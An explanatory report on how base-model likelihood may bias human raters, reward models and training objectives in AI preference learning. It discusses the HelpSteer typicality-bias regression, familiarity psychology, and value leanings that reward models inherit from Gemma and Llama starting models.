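# How base-model likelihood leaks into learned preferences over AI responses

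## What is base-model likelihood, and how could it enter a learned preference?

Base-model likelihood is the probability that a base model assigns to a response. A base model is a language model that has learned only to predict text, before any training on instructions or preferences. Chat assistants start out this way. To turn a base model into an assistant, developers collect judgments about which of two responses to a prompt is better, then train the model towards the preferred responses. Nobody can judge every response by hand, so developers usually automate the scoring with a reward model, which learns from the comparisons to give each response a number, or an AI judge, which is a language model prompted to rate or compare responses. The worry is that base-model likelihood affects these scores, which are meant to measure quality.

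Suppose someone asks why water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain. One answer is "Water boils at a lower temperature at high altitude because atmospheric pressure is lower." Another is "Up there less air leans on the pot, so the water bubbles before it reaches 100 °C." Both are correct, about the same length, and teach the reader the same thing. But textbooks use something close to the first wording, and almost nobody uses the second. A scorer that prefers the first answer may be favoring it because its wording is more common.

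### How a base model assigns probability to a response

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x and the tokens so far, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole response y is the product of these, as Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, set out:

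π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) × π(y₂|x, y₁) × … × π(yₘ|x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

Such products quickly become tiny, so researchers work with logarithms. If a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, its probability is 0.09. Its total log-likelihood is the natural logarithm of 0.09, about −2.41 nats. Dividing by the number of tokens gives the mean log-likelihood, here −0.80. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative mean log-likelihood, here about 2.2, which is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 2.2 equally likely tokens at each step.

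Each of these numbers is calculated for one exact string of tokens. A correct explanation can be worded in thousands of ways, and its probability is spread over all of them. So a response can have a low likelihood because its content is unusual, or only because its wording is unusual.

Total and mean log-likelihood can rank two responses in opposite orders. A ten-token response averaging −1.5 nats per token has a total log-likelihood of −15, while a hundred-token response averaging −1.0 has a total of −100. The short response is more likely as a whole, but the long one is more predictable per token (perplexity 2.7 against 4.5). In this report, "typicality" refers to mean log-likelihood per token unless stated otherwise.

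The total nearly always falls as a response gets longer, so Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, rejected it as a training reward and used the mean. But boilerplate can raise the mean. If you append twenty tokens of it at −0.3 each to the ten-token answer above, the total drops from −15 to −21, but the mean rises from −1.5 to −0.7, and the answer counts as much more typical without being any better.

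The choice between total and mean log-likelihood also matters in practice. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, sampled several answers to each of 500 competition mathematics problems (the MATH500 benchmark) from the base model Qwen2.5-7B. They sampled at low temperature, which favours the likelier tokens at each step, and then kept the answer with the highest total or mean log-likelihood. Selecting by total gave 62.6% correct, no better than a single low-temperature sample (63.1%), while selecting by mean gave 67.2%. But for Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, both rules gave 43.8%. When they instead trained the Qwen base model towards responses with high total log-likelihood, it collapsed into overly short answers.

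### How comparisons become a reward model

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, the assumption that the log-odds of preferring one response to another equal the difference of their rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)]))

A reward gap of 0.4 gives the better response about a 60% chance of winning, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Economists call this formula a logit model of discrete choice. It follows if a chooser perceives each option's reward plus an independent random error, drawn from a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), and picks the option with the larger sum. Real raters break these assumptions in known ways. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, note that raters disagree with one another and that preferences can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

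Training adjusts the rewards to make the observed choices more probable. The loss on one comparison is −log P(winner preferred), which is 0.51 if the winner's reward is 0.4 higher than the loser's and 0.91 if it is 0.4 lower. The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, and both responses answer the same prompt, so any term that depends only on the prompt cancels. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that two reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt, f(x), imply the same preferences and the same optimal model after training. An obscure prompt can therefore make every answer hard to predict without affecting the learned reward, as long as it lowers all the log-likelihoods equally. Differences in log-likelihood between answers to the same prompt do not cancel.

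The network that computes the reward is a pretrained language model with one part replaced. In the usual construction, which Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the network reads the prompt and the response, and a small linear "head" turns its internal state at the last token into a single number. The recipe dates back at least to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), which started from a language model because a reward model has to understand language. The head starts from random values, but nearly everything else in the reward model starts from what the language model already learned. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) identify this starting point as an understudied influence on the scores.

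### What training against the reward does

The next stage trains the language model to produce responses with high reward, while a penalty keeps it close to a reference model, π_ref. This is the model from which preference training starts, usually the base model after it has learned to imitate example answers. The objective is to maximise

E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the average E runs over the trained model's own responses. The KL divergence is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over those same responses, and β, the KL coefficient, sets how much each nat of drift costs. Substituting the definition of KL gives

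E[r(x,y) + β · log π_ref(y|x) − β · log π(y|x)]

So the objective already pays β for every nat of *total* log-likelihood under the reference model, whatever the reward model does. (The last term rewards variety.) The model that maximises the objective has a closed form:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

Two responses with equal reward keep the relative odds they had under the reference model. If one response's reward is 0.4 higher and β is 0.1, its odds against the other increase by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. If β is 1, the same difference in reward increases the odds by a factor of only about 1.5.

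Rafailov and colleagues turned this formula around. Solving it for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β · log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β · log Z(x)

where Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. It depends only on the prompt, so it cancels from every comparison. What remains, β times the log of a probability ratio, is the implicit reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits this ratio to the comparisons directly and never builds a separate reward model.

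An implicit reward measures how much more likely a response is under the trained model than under the reference model, rather than how likely it is overall. A response that was highly probable before training and is equally probable afterwards therefore gets a log-ratio of zero. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) showed that the two can differ by training a small model with an implicit reward to recognise tours of a graph that visit every point once. It picked the valid tour over an invalid one 99.3% of the time on unseen graphs, yet could not generate a single valid tour. Meng and colleagues found a similar gap in ordinary DPO training, where rankings by implicit reward and by mean log-likelihood agreed on only about half of the training pairs.

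Implicit rewards are still sensitive to wording. Razin and colleagues also compared them with explicit rewards (the linear-head kind), using the same data, loss and starting models. The implicit rewards depended more on the specific tokens in a response, and usually did worse when test responses were paraphrased or translated. They did as well as the explicit rewards or better on new subject areas.

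### Notation for the typicality weight

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, proposed a simple equation for the suspected leak. With π_base for the base model, it reads

r(x,y) = r_true(x,y) + α · log π_base(y|x) + noise

Here r_true is the real quality of the response, and α, the typicality weight, is how much each unit of log-likelihood adds to the perceived reward when quality stays the same. Suppose the two answers about boiling water have mean log-likelihoods of −1.2 for the textbook wording and −2.0 for the other, and α is 0.5. The answers are equal in quality, so r_true cancels and the reward gap is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, which means the textbook wording is preferred about 60% of the time.

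The size of α depends on which log-likelihood it multiplies. Zhang and colleagues write the equation with the log-probability of the whole response but estimate α from per-token averages. If two 100-token answers differ by 0.1 in average log-probability per token, they differ by 10 in total log-probability, so an α of 0.5 for per-token averages is equivalent to an α of 0.005 for totals.

Papers also reuse the same letters for other things. The middle column gives the meanings that hold from here on.

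| Symbol | Meaning | Other uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| π_ref | the reference model, where preference training starts | the base model itself (Zhang and colleagues) |
| α | the typicality weight | an exponent on the base model's probability (Talwar and colleagues) |
| β | the KL coefficient; larger means closer to π_ref | a multiplier on the reward, so 1/β in this notation (Christian and colleagues); a scale on mean log-likelihood, with no reference model (Meng and colleagues) |

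### Four routes

A base model's probabilities could reach a learned preference, or the model that training produces from it, in at least four ways.

1. Raters like familiar text. If people or AI judges give higher marks to wording they find easy to process, a reward model that fits their choices perfectly will reproduce that taste.
2. The reward model starts from a base model's weights. Its head reads features that the network developed for predicting text, so some of the old model's leanings may survive even when the comparisons contain no such bias.
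3. The base model decides which responses raters compare. Developers prefer to collect comparisons on outputs from the model in training or its close relatives, and the winner, as Lambert notes, is only better than the alternatives shown; responses that the model rarely produces rarely get a hearing.
4. Training against the reward adds the reference model's probabilities again. The optimum multiplies π_ref by the exponential of the reward, so if the reward already favours likely text, likely text gets credit twice.

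The right fix depends on which of these routes is at work. Better instructions to raters would address their taste for the familiar, but not the effect of inherited weights. The fourth route operates even with an ideal reward, because the penalty is designed to keep the trained model near the reference model.

### Likelihood can also be honest evidence

Base models learn from an enormous amount of text, much of it competent, and a garbled or wrong answer is often also an improbable one. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, showed how far this goes. Their procedure repeatedly rewrites the tail of an answer and decides whether to keep the rewrite using the base model's own probabilities, which pushes towards likelier answers. It uses no reward model, no grader and no further training. On MATH500 it raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 49.6% to 74.8%, against 69.0% for low-temperature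 sampling and 78.5% for a version trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Since the benchmark checks answers against known solutions, a taste for familiar wording cannot explain the gain. (It could explain part of their smaller gains on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, where an AI judge does the scoring.)

Karan and Du warn, however, that maximizing likelihood is not necessarily best for reasoning. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested their sampler on harder competition problems, from AIME 2024, and found accuracy close to that of standard sampling. The share of responses with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share ending in repetitive text, which is very predictable, rose from 6.7% to 13.1%.

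A correlation between reward and likelihood does not by itself show bias. On problems like those in MATH500, a reward model with a typicality weight α of zero would still tend to score likelier answers higher, because more of them are right. Showing bias requires finding that likelier responses score higher than others of equal quality, and the reliability of that test depends on how well quality is measured. If raters care about clarity but the measure records only correctness, any tendency of likelier answers to be clearer will produce a positive α.

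## Do human raters favour text that a base model finds likely?

In October 2025, Zhang and colleagues proposed that people who rate AI responses systematically favour conventional text. They call this tendency typicality bias, and they offered it as one reason why chat models tell the same few jokes over and over. In their equation for the perceived reward, the hypothesis is that the typicality weight α is above zero. The equation's noise term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels from every comparison, and the unpredictability of individual choices has to come from the Bradley–Terry formula instead. The equation also assumes that an extra nat of log-likelihood adds the same amount to the reward whether the text is close to gibberish or already boilerplate, which is a stronger assumption than a positive α.

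### The psychology of familiarity

Zhang and colleagues draw on several older findings in psychology. The best known is the mere-exposure effect, in which people come to like things more after seeing them repeatedly, even if they gain nothing from it. In the original 1968 experiments, Robert Zajonc showed people nonsense words, Chinese-like characters and photographs of faces, some of them up to 25 times. He then asked how much they liked each face, or how favourable they guessed each word's meaning to be. *Stimulus Threat and Exposure Context Modulate the Effect of Mere Exposure* describes later studies that found the effect with shapes and with people planted by the experimenters.

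The effect has limits. According to *Headlines win elections*, a study of voting, about ten presentations produce it reliably, but thirty or more can reverse it for some stimuli. *Exposure Is Not Enough* reports that Robert Bornstein's 1989 meta-analysis found stronger effects for exposures of under a second than for longer ones. In *The mere exposure effect depends on an odor’s initial pleasantness*, Delplanque, Coppin and colleagues (2015) found that repeated exposure raised people's ratings of neutral and mildly pleasant odours, but not of unpleasant or very pleasant ones.

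Rating an AI answer is rather different. The rater applies written criteria to a new answer, usually after reading it once, and has seen at most some of its phrases before. A phrase that is likely under the base model may also be unfamiliar to the rater. For example, a model trained on a large part of the internet assigns a high probability to "atmospheric pressure" after a question about boiling water, whether or not the rater remembers any physics.

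Two of the other findings that Zhang and colleagues cite are even less directly related. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's 1973 work on availability asked people to judge frequencies, for example whether K is more often the first or the third letter of an English word. People relied on how easily examples came to mind, but the work did not measure what they liked. Joan Meyers-Levy and Alice Tybout's 1989 study of schema congruity did measure liking, for new consumer products. It found that people preferred products that departed moderately from their category to products that fitted it perfectly, which if anything is evidence against a simple preference for typical things.

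Processing fluency, the ease with which people take something in, is a better fit. In one experiment in *When Challenging Art Gets Liked*, 24 participants at the University of Vienna rated how much they liked a set of portraits. They preferred portraits that were easy to process over those that were hard, while repeating the portraits made no detectable difference. Fluency also has a direct link to language models, since the psycholinguistic studies that Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) cite in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* show that less predictable words take more effort to process.

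Raters might therefore favour likely text, because it is easier to read and people like what is easy to take in. But the portrait study measured how much people liked pictures. Only ratings of written answers can show whether the preference holds when people judge how helpful an answer is.

### Ratings of machine-written text rise with likelihood, then fall

Researchers compared human ratings with model likelihood well before anyone proposed typicality bias. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) asked 146 crowdworkers to rate text by GPT-2, an early language model, on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality". Every sample was 30 tokens long, so length could not affect the result. Ratings rose with total log-likelihood up to about −58 (−1.9 nats per token) and then fell, a drop the researchers called the likelihood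 trap. Text with very low likelihood was nonsense, and text with very high likelihood tended to be repetitive. Fewer than 0.5% of GPT-2's ordinary samples lay beyond the turning point, so likelier text got better ratings across nearly everything the model would normally write.

Meister and colleagues proposed that the turning point arises because people prefer text whose information content is close to the average for natural language, since text with too much information is hard to follow and text with too little is dull. They collected ratings of more than 3,000 machine-written stories and summaries. The highest-ranked stories clustered around the model's average information content, while the lowest-ranked were often far too predictable. The pattern held when they divided information content by length.

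Creative writing may be best when it is quite unpredictable. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) scored human-written story continuations for quality and compared the scores with how surprising the text was under various language models. In 34% of the combinations of model and dataset, quality rose with surprise and then fell, peaking on average about two standard deviations above the mean surprise. The quality scores came from a reward model trained on experts' preferences, so this is only indirect evidence about people.

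These results mean that α cannot be the same for all text. It is better treated as the average slope over the responses the raters saw. That average could be positive for ordinary answers to factual questions, close to zero near the turning point, and negative for stories or text that is already repetitive.

### The HelpSteer regression

Estimating α requires holding quality fixed, which none of these studies did. Zhang and colleagues tried to estimate it with HelpSteer (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), a dataset built at the chip company NVIDIA. About 200 trained raters in the United States scored the responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They scored each response on its own rather than choosing between two. Zhang and colleagues later created the comparisons by pairing responses to the same prompt.

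They formed 6,874 pairs of responses with the same correctness rating, using correctness as a proxy for r_true and helpfulness ratings as a proxy for the reward. They then computed the mean log-likelihood of each response under two large base models, Llama 3.1 405B Base and GLM-4.5 Base, and fitted the equation. A positive α̂ (the estimate of α) means that the response the base model finds more likely tends to have the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM. If α were zero, estimates this far from zero would occur by chance less than once in 10¹⁴ tries.

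Zhang and colleagues also ran the regression on a larger set of 28,283 HelpSteer pairs. The last two columns below are derived from the published figures.

| Pairs | Base model | α̂ | Odds ratio per standard deviation | Size of one standard deviation (nats per token) | Chance that the likelier response wins, one standard deviation apart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6,874, equal correctness | Llama 3.1 405B | 0.57 | 1.42 | 0.62 | 59% |
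| 6,874, equal correctness | GLM-4.5 | 0.65 | 1.47 | 0.59 | 60% |
| 28,283 | both | 0.46 to 0.49 | about 1.8 | about 1.2 | 64% |

The larger set has a smaller α̂ and yet a larger odds ratio, which looks like a contradiction. The two numbers use different units. α̂ is the effect of one nat per token, while the odds ratio is the effect of one standard deviation of the gap between paired responses, so

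odds ratio = exp(α̂ × standard deviation of the gap)

With α̂ = 0.57 and an odds ratio of 1.42, the standard deviation of the log-likelihood gaps must be ln(1.42)/0.57, or about 0.62 nats. In the larger set it is about 1.2 nats. Each nat has slightly less effect there, but the gaps are about twice as spread out, so a typical gap has more effect. α̂ is the better number for comparing the strength of the bias between datasets, because the odds ratio also depends on how varied the responses are.

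If the gaps in the matched pairs follow a bell curve, the likelier response has the higher rating about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The Decoder's *Verbalized Sampling is a simple prompt technique* said that raters "almost always" picked the likelier answer, but the regression shows a much weaker preference. A preference this small would be hard to notice in any single judgment. It can still matter a good deal once a model trains against it, because training reinforces whatever consistently earns reward.

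The result is more convincing because a single in-house model with 43 billion parameters wrote all the responses in HelpSteer, four per prompt, so the correlation cannot come from differences between models. In a dataset that mixes strong and weak models, the stronger ones might write answers that are both more fluent and more useful, which would create a correlation even if raters had no bias towards likely text.

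### Four datasets and five base models

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the pattern held more widely. They took 2,500 pairs from each of four preference datasets and counted how often the preferred response was also the likelier one under each of five base models. The rates ranged from 54% to 62%, compared with the 50% expected by chance. With 2,500 pairs, the standard error is one percentage point, so even 54% is unlikely to be due to chance.

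This count is weaker evidence than the regression because it does not control for quality. Zhang and colleagues also do not say whether they used total or mean log-likelihoods for the count. If raters tend to prefer longer responses, using the total would hide part of the effect, and using the mean might exaggerate it.

GPT-4, rather than humans, wrote the preference labels in UltraFeedback, one of the four datasets, as Zhang and colleagues note. These labels are not a safe substitute for human judgments on this question. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) compared several AI judges with human voters and found that every AI judge changed its verdicts more with differences in perplexity than the humans did.

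As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent re-analysis of the HelpSteer regression. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) took up typicality bias but tested AI judges of short stories, so its results do not show what human raters prefer.

### Equal correctness is not equal quality

The main weakness of the HelpSteer result is that correctness is only one part of quality. Wang and colleagues define correctness as including all the pertinent facts without errors, so matching on it controls for accuracy and some of what people mean by completeness. It doesn't control for clarity, which they count under coherence, so α̂ could be positive merely because likelier answers are clearer.

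Wang and colleagues, who created the dataset, used perplexity under a base model, Llama 2 13B, as an automatic measure of how coherent their own trained model's answers were. They counted lower perplexity, meaning higher likelihood, as more coherent. Zhang and colleagues use the same quantity to measure bias.

In HelpSteer's ratings, correctness has a 0.8525 correlation with helpfulness, so it alone accounts for 72.7% of the variation in helpfulness. Wang and colleagues report that all four attributes together account for 73.0%, so coherence, complexity and verbosity add only about 0.3 percentage points beyond correctness. This makes it less likely that coherence, at least as the raters scored it, explains the whole effect. But a five-step scale is coarse, and with an average coherence score of 3.3 out of 4, many responses must have received the same score despite real differences in clarity.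 Matching pairs on coherence too would be easy, because HelpSteer has coherence ratings for every response.

Errors in the correctness ratings can make α̂ too high or too low. Suppose two answers both get a 3, but one is slightly more accurate. If accurate text is likelier on average, that answer will tend to have both the higher likelihood and the higher helpfulness rating, and the regression will attribute the difference to typicality. But Zhang and colleagues cite research suggesting that people find easily processed statements truer. If familiar wording also raises the correctness rating, then matching on correctness removes part of the bias that the regression is meant to measure, and α̂ is too low.

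The kind of prompt also matters. HelpSteer's prompts average about 2,500 characters and its responses about 500, because many prompts supply a passage and ask for a summary, a rewrite or an answer drawn from it. A base model gives high probability to words that repeat a passage in its context, so high likelihood on these prompts partly indicates that an answer stays close to its source. Raters have good reason to reward that closeness, and doing so is different from preferring conventional text.

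Finally, the published regression has no term for length. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) found that mean log-likelihood rises with length in reasoning data, and in HelpSteer more verbose answers got somewhat higher helpfulness ratings (a correlation of 0.26). Some of α̂ could therefore be an effect of length. Part of such a pattern can come from how likelihood is scored. Nik Khah and Bahreini found that very short texts look unpredictable if a model scores them without the prompt, because the opening tokens are always hard to guess. However, the equation Zhang and colleagues fit conditions on the prompt, as Nik Khah and Bahreini recommend.

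A repeat on newer data would reduce some of these problems. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), the successor dataset, helpfulness has a correlation of only 0.06 with verbosity and 0.94 with correctness. Correctness leaves about 11% of the variation in helpfulness unexplained, compared with 27% in the original dataset, so typicality or anything else also has less room to have an effect.

### Should raters favour likely text?

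Even if raters do prefer likely text, one can argue that this preference is not a bias.

*A Probability–Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024) describes a common assumption in the field that a string with a high probability under a base model should be more like what a person would write, so readers should judge it to be better. There is good evidence for this at the lower end of the probability scale. Wang and colleagues report that perplexity under Llama 2 13B is enough to distinguish a genuine text from a shuffled copy of itself in 98.5% of cases for Reddit posts and 99.7% for legal documents.

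Conventional wording is also useful in itself. A reader who learns that "atmospheric pressure is lower" at altitude has a term to look up and recognise in other books, which "less air leans on the pot" doesn't provide. A rater who prefers the first wording could therefore be judging helpfulness correctly. A rater who cannot check every fact might also reasonably treat standard phrasing as a sign that the writer knows the subject.

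This argument is strong and probably explains some of the effect, but it gets weaker as the responses improve. Telling a text from a shuffled copy is easy, and few raters of modern AI responses see anything so broken. When both answers are fluent and correct, a difference in likelihood mostly reflects how common the subject matter and wording are. The studies of GPT-2 and of story generation show that above a certain point, higher likelihood goes with worse text. Likelihood is therefore a good indicator of quality when quality varies widely, but a much weaker one in close comparisons between good answers, where typicality could affect which one raters prefer.

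Rewarding familiarity separately can also count the same benefit twice. If a familiar phrase makes an answer clearer, r_true should already include that benefit as part of the answer's quality, and α is the preference for likely text that remains. A rater who has understood both answers and found them equally clear gains nothing by giving extra credit to the likelier one. Using familiarity as a clue makes sense only while the rater is unsure about quality, and a reward model trained on those ratings will keep rewarding familiarity when it is misleading.

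The disagreement is therefore about what r_true includes. If it includes only correctness, as in the HelpSteer regression, α is very probably positive. Adding clarity and ease of use must make α smaller if likelier answers tend to be clearer, but the available data do not show by how much.

### Do raters have settled preferences?

Everything above assumes that raters actually have the preferences their ratings report, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that they often don't. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions they have no opinion on, and may answer differently a few months later. In other cases, people form a preference on the spot, based on whatever features of the question catch their attention.

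Ratings of AI responses show some of this instability. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people repeat 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices, and they favoured the same response 68% of the time. The sample is so small that the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower. If each person has a usual choice and makes it independently on each occasion, 68% agreement implies that they make that choice about 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). The study excluded "slightly better" verdicts when testing models because they were too inconsistent. HelpSteer's matched pairs are probably similarly close calls, since the two responses come from the same model and have the same correctness rating.

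The effect on α depends on the kind of instability. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a careless annotator as someone who sometimes flips a coin. Coin flips pull every preference towards 50%. If the likelier answer would win 60% of careful comparisons and a fifth of the labels are coin flips, it wins only 58%, and the estimate of α is about 20% too low. The bias among attentive raters is then larger than the regression estimate.

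When raters have no view about which answer is better and form a preference on the spot, easy wording may well influence their choice. Ghafouri and colleagues list surface wording among the features that can systematically sway such choices, and they point out that random-utility models such as Bradley–Terry do not distinguish this from a genuine weak preference. They also show that the effects of inconsistent raters do not simply cancel out. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from two datasets, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Those ratings concerned harm and values, so they do not show that typicality swayed anyone.

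One check that Ghafouri and colleagues recommend is to give raters equivalent items in different wording and see whether their judgments change. For AI responses, researchers would rewrite one answer in more and less likely words while keeping the content and length the same, like the two explanations of boiling water. This would test for typicality bias more directly than HelpSteer can, because HelpSteer's paired responses are separate attempts at the same prompt and usually differ in content as well as wording.

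## Do reward models take over preferences from the base model they are built on?

A reward model might favor familiar text even if raters did not, because it starts from the weights of a language model. It could inherit the language model's associations. For example, if the language model's training text often praised freedom, the reward model may give higher scores to answers about freedom. The reward model could also score text higher simply because the language model gives it a high probability, whatever the text is about. The typicality weight α measures only this second effect. The two effects are easy to confuse because a language model that associates greatness with freedom also gives "freedom" a high probability when someone asks what is greatest.

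Most reward models start from an instruction-tuned model, which is a base model with further training in following instructions. Papers often call this a base model too, so "starting model" below means whichever model the reward model was trained from.

### Scoring every word as an answer

In January 2026, Christian and colleagues published a direct test of whether reward models inherit preferences from their base models. Their method, exhaustive token search, uses questions that one word can answer. They give the reward model every token in its vocabulary as a response, one at a time, and rank the scores, so they are certain to find the highest-scoring one-token answer.

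Some of the same researchers had introduced the method in 2025 with the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained two reward models on the same comparisons. The one built on Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, scored variants of "Love" highest, while the one built on Llama, Meta's family, scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

In their 2026 study, Christian and colleagues tested ten leading reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard, six built on Llama and four on Gemma. They wrote 54 versions of the question, with small changes in wording. Half asked for the best or greatest thing and half for the worst. To measure values from the word rankings, they used a dictionary that psychologists had compiled for two broad dimensions, agency and communion. Agency words concern a person's own goals ("success", "freedom", "ability"), and communion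 words concern relationships ("love", "family", "friendship").

On the positive questions, the Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma ones did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The averages differed by about 0.4 standard deviations (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). If the distributions were bell-shaped, the average of the higher group would exceed about 66% of the lower group. The Llama models favored agency only relative to the Gemma models. Their ten top-scoring tokens included an average of 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, compared with 5 and none for the Gemma models.

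When the question asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed, and the Llama reward models ranked communion words higher. This rules out the explanation that a reward model scores "love" highly just because the word is common, since it would then score "love" highly on both questions. Results from a second dictionary, of moral terms, were less consistent. The ranking of care words reversed in the same way, but the Llama reward models ranked authority words higher on both positive and negative questions, and the Gemma ones did the same with loyalty and sanctity words. A preference for those words regardless of the question could explain the authority, loyalty and sanctity results.

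The reversal does not rule out an effect of likelihood, however, because likelihood also depends on the question. "Love" is a much more probable answer to the question about the greatest thing than to the question about the worst thing.

### The same split in the language models' probabilities

Christian and colleagues then compared the log-probabilities that two language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, assign to 82 agency and communion nouns, all of them single tokens in both vocabularies. The instruction-tuned and pretrained versions both showed the same split as the reward models, including the reversal on negative questions. The pretrained versions are base models in the strict sense, so the split existed before any training on instructions or preferences.

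They also asked which words separate the two families most. The log-ratio behind DPO's implicit reward can be computed for any two models, even if neither was trained from the other. For Gemma and Llama, it gives the reward that would have turned Gemma into Llama.

The raw log-ratio has a practical flaw. Suppose a junk token has a probability of 10⁻¹² under Gemma and 10⁻⁹ under Llama. Its log-ratio is 6.9, more than double the 3.0 of a word that goes from 2% to 40%, although neither model would ever produce the junk token. Christian and colleagues fixed this by weighting the log-ratio by the token's average probability under the two models:

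MWLR = ½ (p + q) × (log q − log p)

Here p is the probability under the first model and q the probability under the second. The mixture-weighted log-ratio is about 0.000000003 for the junk token and 0.63 for the word. The measure was tested by comparing the original Gemma with a copy trained to answer with ten words such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". It ranked all ten words at the top and did as well as any of the eight measures tried.

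In the comparison going from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" scored highest (0.50) among the 85,517 tokens the models share. A pair of asterisks, which starts bold text, scored lowest (−0.51), and "Love" scored second lowest (−0.39). "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

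This is good evidence that the reward models' lean began in pretraining, but weaker evidence about α, because Christian and colleagues compare averages for groups of words across families. Estimating α would require a word-by-word comparison within one reward model.

### How much of the lean survives training

The public reward models differ in more than their starting models, so Christian and colleagues trained their own. They started from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and kept the comparisons, loss and settings identical. In one pair of runs, they used about 77,000 comparisons from the public Skywork dataset and saved a copy of each reward model every 1,000 steps.

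The gap between the Gemma and Llama reward models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first 4,000 of 9,578 steps, and then levelled off without closing. Among the words whose scores changed most, the Gemma model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice", while the Llama model raised its scores for communion words such as "families", which brought the two closer together.

Further runs used between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from a second dataset, Unified Feedback. The source of the data made little difference, but the amount mattered. Reducing the gap between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 comparisons. A reward model built on a third starting model, Qwen2.5-3B, leaned towards communion even more than Gemma's. Its gap with the other two remained at the largest amount of data, and did not narrow at all with Skywork data.

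Of the reward models compared, another group's "generalizable reward models" were trained on the largest datasets. These models keep the part of the network that generates text and add a regulariser, a penalty during training that preserves that ability. The Llama and Gemma versions still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 preference comparisons. The regulariser may well preserve the base model's leanings along with its abilities, but these models were also trained on different data from the controlled runs, so the regulariser is only a possible cause of the remaining difference.

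The controlled runs used low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Training all the weights might remove more of the starting model's bias. Even so, the runs show that the same comparisons can produce different reward models from different starting models, and raters' tastes alone can't explain that difference.

They also contain evidence that reward models do not simply compute likelihood. After training, the five top-scoring tokens for the Qwen reward model included "ERCHANTABILITY", a fragment of a word from warranty disclaimers. The Llama reward model's top five included "groot" and ".SUCCESS". Language models are very unlikely to give these answers, so a score that tracked likelihood would have put them near the bottom. Such oddities may be rarer in practice, because reward models usually score paragraphs rather than one-word answers.

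### Why the reward can differ from the probability

A language model computes the probability of a word from its internal state *before* it reads the word. An explicit reward model computes a score from its internal state *after* it has read the whole response. Razin and colleagues worked out what this means for training. Suppose the internal states stay fixed and only the linear head learns. After one training step on a comparison, the reward of some new response changes in proportion to

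⟨h_new, h_chosen − h_rejected⟩

where h is the internal state for each response and the brackets denote an inner product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. The new response gains reward if its state resembles the chosen response's more than the rejected one's. Pretraining largely determines which responses have similar states, and this is a plausible way for associations to carry over. If a starting model represents "freedom" and "success" as close to other things people praise, a few comparisons will raise them all.

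Razin and colleagues showed how badly an implicit reward model can fail because it depends on exact tokens. They trained implicit and explicit reward models to prefer agreement with a statement over disagreement, and both kinds ranked the original wordings perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, the explicit models still ranked 100% of pairs correctly, but the implicit models ranked only about 2% correctly. Guessing would have given 50%, so training on one wording had pushed the implicit models' rankings of the paraphrases in the wrong direction. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) had already found that DPO's implicit rewards consistently did worse than explicit ones in models of 2 to 7 billion parameters.

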